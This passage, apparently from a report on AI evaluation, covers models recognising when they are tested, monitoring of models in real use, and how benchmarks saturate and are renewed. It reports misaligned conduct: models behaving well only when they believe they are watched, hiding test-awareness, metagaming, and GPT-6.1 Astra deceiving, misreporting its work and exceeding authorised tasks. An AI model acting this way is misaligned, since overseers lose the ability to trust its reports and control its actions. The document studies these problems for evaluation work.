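Agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model generate the responses of the agent's tools, and asked a judge model to pick out the real run from a pair. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult sources including the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses.

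A sample of old conversations will probably miss very rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't include situations that arise only when a new model gains new capabilities. Staged tests, despite their faults, are still needed for both.

Most outside researchers have no access to a company's conversations, but they can run a rough independent check with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The rates simulated with WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

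### Internal readings and monitoring

Experiments like Anthropic's can reveal when a model recognises a test without saying so, but they require access to the model's inner workings, which outside evaluators seldom have. The readings also need careful interpretation, because an internal pattern that can push a model towards a behaviour isn't necessarily what normally produces it. Heidari and colleagues made models talk more about being tested by strengthening such a pattern, even though its natural strength hardly predicted such talk.

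Developers are also tempted to train this awareness out of models. As with cheating, penalising a model for its written reasoning may only teach it to hide its awareness, and OpenAI warns that penalising its internal signals may do the same. Developers could not then tell whether a fall in measured awareness was real.

Monitoring a model in real use requires no staged scenarios. While Anthropic's staff were using early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for programming, an older model checked about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions. It found occasional security-sensitive steps, such as pushing a change that nobody had explicitly requested, but no attempt to hide them. Anthropic has two main reasons for trusting its tests despite the model's awareness of being tested: it saw no significant disagreement between the tests and this pilot use, and many of its less obvious scenarios never prompted the model to mention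 a test. However, the pilot covered ordinary work, where extreme temptations are rare, and its findings depend on what the older model could catch.

OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses. These low rates still matter because a model may behave well only when it believes it is being monitored. If so, monitoring will reveal few problems until the model mistakenly believes it is unmonitored.

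### GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests of conduct can still find serious faults. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests. In that account, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

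Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. It calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

If recognising a test mainly makes models behave better, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A failure is less conclusive if the model thought the test was a game. The press reports don't include failure rates or mention whether the model recognised the tests. The case therefore shows that recognition hasn't made conduct tests useless, but not how many faults they miss.

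The decision meant holding back a model that was better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a job is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

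OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the deceptive behaviour and to use further training that rewards the correct behaviour. If that training uses situations like those in the two failed evaluations, OpenAI will need to test the model in different situations to find out whether the training worked.

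## How benchmarks are renewed, and what renewal achieves

Tests of ability also need new questions once developers have worked on the same ones for years. Evaluators can write new questions of the same kind, keep the questions secret, use only problems newer than the model, or switch to a harder test. The oldest good evidence on renewal comes from researchers who rebuilt a famous test as faithfully as they could and tested the same models on it.

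### ImageNetV2: lower scores, similar ranking

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into categories such as dog breeds and kitchen tools. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition systems on the same 50,000 photographs and kept whatever techniques raised the score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested how much of this progress carried over to new photographs. They collected photographs from Flickr and asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each one showed its assigned category. They then chose 10,000 that workers had recognised about as often as the originals.

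Accuracy on the new set of photographs, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original set. The ranking of systems hardly changed, and each point gained on the old photographs came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. This is evidence that the gains did not come only from tuning systems to the old photographs, since the most heavily tuned systems should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they chose photographs that workers recognised more readily, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the originals.

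*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained how careful matching could select harder photographs. Suppose that 90% of workers would recognise the category in a clear photograph and 50% in a doubtful one, and that ten workers judge each photograph. A doubtful photograph gets exactly seven votes about twice as often as a clear one. If 80% of a collection is clear, the photographs with seven votes have a true recognition rate of 76% on average. If only half of it is clear, the average is 63%. Someone who matches photographs from the two collections by their votes will therefore pick harder ones from the collection with fewer clear photographs.

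After measuring recognition again and correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. Some of the remainder may be overfitting, but most of the systems' apparent failure came from how people chose the photographs.

### GSM1k: some developers' models fell and others didn't

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI did the same for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. For the new test, GSM1k, people wrote over 1,000 word problems without help from a language model. The team matched GSM1k to GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems.

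The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the revised one. Several families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems also tended to show larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems.

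The uneven drops are better evidence of contamination than a general fall would be. If the new problems were simply harder, as with ImageNetV2, nearly every model should have lost points. Small drops still can't be interpreted, because for a model scoring near 80%, the difference between two sets of 1,000 problems has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Even the models whose scores dropped most solved many problems they couldn't have seen, so they had learned some arithmetic as well.

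Any outside group can write a new equivalent of a benchmark without the original makers' permission, but it has to pay people to write and check every item, and the new set is useful only until it leaks. Scale AI initially kept GSM1k private to prevent such a leak. An equivalent set is also no harder than the original, so it can show whether old scores were inflated but can't separate models for which the original is too easy.

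### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied which benchmarks models outgrow. They took 60 text-based benchmarks, recorded the top five scores on each and asked how large the gap between first and fifth was compared with the noise. Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1. With s₁ and s₅ as the first and fifth scores and n as the number of questions, it is

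index = exp( −(s₁ − s₅)² / SE² )

SE² = [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / √n

This is Miller's standard error for the difference between two models, except that it divides by the square root of n instead of n, so a benchmark with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22 questions.

Suppose that the best model scores 80.9% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 77%:

| | Default setting | All 500 questions count fully |
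|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the difference | 12.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Gap of 3.9 points, in standard errors | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| Saturation index | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and with the full count the largest would almost never appear saturated. They tested other settings and found that the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full count). But only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label when every question counted. They say most changes were between neighbouring labels, yet three of their five worked examples would move by two or more labels. The index for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, would fall from 0.92 to 0.14. The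 index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks, but its labels mean little.

In the example, the index indicates low saturation when it is calculated with the full count. But the gap between the two models is 3.9 points, smaller than the 95% margin of 5 points, so an ordinary statistical test would not distinguish them.

At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. In a joint analysis of many properties, age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. The finding about size comes partly from the formula itself, since the same two scores on 5,000 questions would give 0.72 instead of 0.90. Writing more questions is still good advice, but that was clear without this study.

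The finding about age is less certain. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Scores have risen so fast on every test in the earlier sections that it would be surprising if age made no difference, but these data are only weak evidence that it does.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, though the best models have since nearly mastered its first two versions. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, nor were those with private data less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on private data alone.

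However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study found no benefit from privacy, but it could hardly have detected one. It also measured saturation, while privacy mainly guards against remembered answers. A private test is still saturated if every strong model passes it without having seen the answers.

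### Artificial Analysis's index and the fall of Kimi K3.1 Pro

While that study was finding no benefit from private data, Artificial Analysis was giving it more weight in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make the index harder to game. It announced a second update that month that raised the weight to 45%, and version 5, released in late October, raised it to 60%.

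Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in fourth place. A week later it ranked ninth on version 5, according to *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026). Its distance from the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, concludes that the new version removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions.

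That may be true, but version 5 changed far more than the amount of private data. The table draws on the methodology page of Artificial Analysis:

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Private questions or answers | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Yes | New |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes | None |
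| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | Yes | Questions revised |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes | Easier problems removed |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business apps | 5% | Yes | None |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing | 15% | No | New |
| HLE-Diamond | Refined questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No | New |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 10% | No | None |
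| GDP.pdf | Long documents | 5% | No | Weight halved |

The index also dropped four older tests. New tests make up 40% of its weight, revised tests 25%, and unchanged tests the remaining 35%.

FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for the whole increase in the share of private data from 45% to 60%. Kimi scored 25.5% on it, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. IT之家 reports that Kimi trailed most noticeably on HLE-Diamond, with 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, with 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can download the questions for these two benchmarks. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so the gap on it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5.

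Pearl quotes another explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Chinese laboratories had not made mathematics and science a priority. Kimi's scores on the two public tests fit that explanation well. They also fit a version of the gaming explanation, because developers had had less time to practise for tests that were new to the index. If so, the novelty of the questions exposed the problem, rather than their secrecy. Either explanation can also account for Kimi having the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that was already in the index.

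To isolate the effect of secrecy, evaluators would have to write one set of questions, publish a random half and compare models' scores on the two halves a year later. Artificial Analysis has had a similar split. It published 600 of the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience and later removed them. If those 600 were a fair sample, a model's score on them minus its score on the other 5,400 would estimate how much publication raised its score. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

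### What secrecy costs

The owners of a private test decide who may take it and who may check it, and outsiders have to trust them. The errors in FrontierMath stayed in the test for more than a year, and few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have looked for them. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model sends the questions to its developer's computers.

CritPt compromises by publishing its physics problems but keeping the answers on a grading server. Artificial Analysis says that access to the server is granted case by case to approved laboratories and researchers. Outsiders can read the questions and object to ambiguous ones, but they can't check the answer key. A developer can still write its own solutions and train on them.

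A benchmark's owner can also test models that nobody else can use yet. Artificial Analysis evaluated Google's Gemini 4 Carbon before its release, and Google announced the model the day after version 5 of the index came out. Google said in the second sentence of its announcement that the model ranks first on the new version.

### Problems newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its training data ended. To build *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore collected programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recorded when each one appeared. An evaluator who knows when a model's training data ends can then score it only on later problems.

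Problems' publication dates can also reveal contamination. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, while OpenAI's models had steadier scores. Such a sudden drop strongly suggests that the model had seen the older problems, although contest problems may also become harder over time. Comparing several models on problems from the same months helps to separate these explanations, because harder problems should lower every model's scores.

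White, Dooley and colleagues (2025) applied the idea more broadly in *LiveBench*, which takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers and replaces them regularly.

Both benchmarks have still become saturated. Akhtar and colleagues give LiveBench a saturation index of 0.99 and LiveCodeBench 0.77. If the index were calculated from the full count of questions, LiveBench would still have 0.70, but LiveCodeBench would fall to nearly zero, so the finding is robust only for LiveBench. The top five models on LiveBench scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another. They may have temporarily stalled at the same level, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

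Adding new problems of the same difficulty doesn't keep a benchmark challenging as models improve. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench from version 4.0 of its index, along with a mathematics competition and a general-knowledge test, and added tests of economically useful work.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, so its maintainers don't have to write them, but the contest organisers decide what kinds of problems are available. Recent problems are also scarce. If 400 appear in a year and a model's training data ends three months before the test, only about 100 are too new to be in that data. For a model that solves half of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Evaluators can wait for more problems, but by then the developer will probably have released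 another model.

Adversarial collection, as in ANLI, is a more direct way to keep a benchmark difficult, because writers keep adding items that the latest model fails. It has the drawbacks described earlier for language-inference tests, and someone has to pay the writers for as long as the benchmark runs.

### Linking old scores to new ones

Whenever evaluators replace a test, they interrupt the record of progress, because new scores aren't comparable with old ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 led an earlier version of its index in August 2026 with 63 points. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on version 5, though nobody thinks it is a worse model. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka lists each version of the index separately in his gallery of models so that readers don't compare scores across versions.

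The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one for its difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. In the usual form of such a model,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

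Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Take two benchmarks with a slope of 1, and set the old one's difficulty at 0:

1. Model A takes only the old benchmark and scores 73%. The formula gives it a capability of 1.
2. Model B scores 95% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 3.
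3. Model B also takes the new benchmark and scores 50%, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. Model C takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%. Its capability is therefore 4.

Models A and C have no test in common, but the formula predicts that A would score about 12% on the new benchmark and C about 98% on the old one. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the models and benchmarks at once.

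In this example, the comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. Suppose B had memorised some of the old answers and would otherwise have scored 88%. B's capability would then be 2, the new benchmark's difficulty would also be 2, and C's capability would be 3 instead of 4. One contaminated score distorts the comparison less when many models have taken both benchmarks, but adding more models would not remove the error if most of them had memorised part of the old one.

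Epoch AI corrects the scores before fitting them. It sets the score for random guessing to zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, counts solving every valid problem as 100%. On the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 40%, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 31% becomes about 52%, assuming that the model passed none of the faulty problems. Epoch AI also leaves out models with fewer than four scores. For the rest, it uses each model's best result on each benchmark, which slightly favors models that evaluators have tested in more ways.

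The resulting scale has no maximum and no natural unit. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that only relative changes in the rate of progress are meaningful. The scale lets researchers check whether progress is speeding up, which they couldn't do with a series of tests that each saturate within a year or two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

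That result depends on treating capability as a single quantity. Kearns found that model size dominates most scores, which suggests that one number captures a lot, but a single number can't show that a model is strong in programming and weak in science, as Kimi's results suggest it is. The index will also rise faster than models' general capability if developers concentrate on the skills that the newest benchmarks test.

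Linking costs much less than building a new benchmark because it mostly reuses published scores. It also keeps saturated tests useful, since Epoch AI needs GSM8K and other old benchmarks to connect models from 2023 with later ones. The index's maintainers choose which benchmarks to include. Ho, who works on the index, discloses that Google DeepMind funded the research behind the method and that DeepMind researchers took part. The index ranks Google's models along with others, but Epoch AI has made its implementation public.

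Artificial Analysis released its own linked scale, the Progress Index, with version 5. IT之家 reports that it covers models since November 2022 and borrows from Epoch AI's approach, while the Intelligence Index remains the company's measure of the current best models.

### Keeping passed tests

A saturated test can still show that something has broken. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, from its index in September 2026 because the best models had saturated it. The company still runs it on every new release.

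A test is more sensitive to deterioration when scores are near the maximum. If one version of a model scores 99% on 500 questions and the next scores 97%, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.7 points, so the drop is probably real. At 80% and 78%, the margin is about 5 points, and the same drop could easily be chance. Developers can also investigate individual questions that every earlier version passed and the new one repeatedly fails.

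Contamination can also undermine regression tests, because a model that has memorised the answers may keep passing after the underlying ability has declined. Regression tests for conduct are also limited because a model may recognise an old, widely discussed scenario more easily than a new one.

The main expense is running a growing collection of tests before every release. A test is useful only if somebody acts on a bad result. For most regression tests, the developer alone decides how large a drop in score is acceptable, and outsiders never see the results.

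### Deciding when to retire a test

Evaluators can retire individual questions instead of a whole test. Seven leading models had solved 30 of CritPt's 70 problems in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40. This leaves scores some room to rise again, but it also raises the share of problems that contain errors, as the filters did in Humanity's Last Exam. A score based on only 40 problems is imprecise, too. Running each problem five times reduces the noise from the model's inconsistency, but not from having so few problems.

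Repairing a test can be wasted effort if the test is retired soon afterwards. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to 16 of the 100 questions in its long-document test, and in October it dropped the test from the index.

Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a test, for example once the top models are statistically indistinguishable. Such a rule protects against the suspicion that somebody removed a test because of who was winning. OpenAI faced that suspicion when it criticised SWE-bench Pro, a test on which its coding agent did comparatively badly. But the rule needs a measure and a threshold, and the saturation index can't provide them yet. A rule that retired tests with an index above 0.9 would retire the 500-question example at the default setting but keep it if every question counted fully.

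datamager, a blogger who reanalysed Artificial Analysis's published scores, proposes a rule for the whole index. It should always contain at least three tests that are harder than the best models can manage, no test should carry more than 40% of the measurement, and the company should replace any test that it expects to saturate within six months. By datamager's count, only two tests are currently hard enough. The weak point is the forecast. Few people would have predicted how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose after its release.

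Artificial Analysis has so far decided for itself when to change its index. It says that it held back changes during several major launches in 2026 to keep the index stable, then decided that progress was too fast to wait. It released two interim versions in September and version 5 the following month. Delaying changes and releasing them are both defensible, but each affects which company can claim first place. Pearl points out that Artificial Analysis is a private firm, apparently founded in 2023, not a standards body. The newsletter that reported on version 4.0 disclosed that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has invested in the firm.

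The company publishes its weights, its changes and each model's score on each test, so readers who disagree with its choices can calculate a different average. datamager says this openness made the reanalysis possible.
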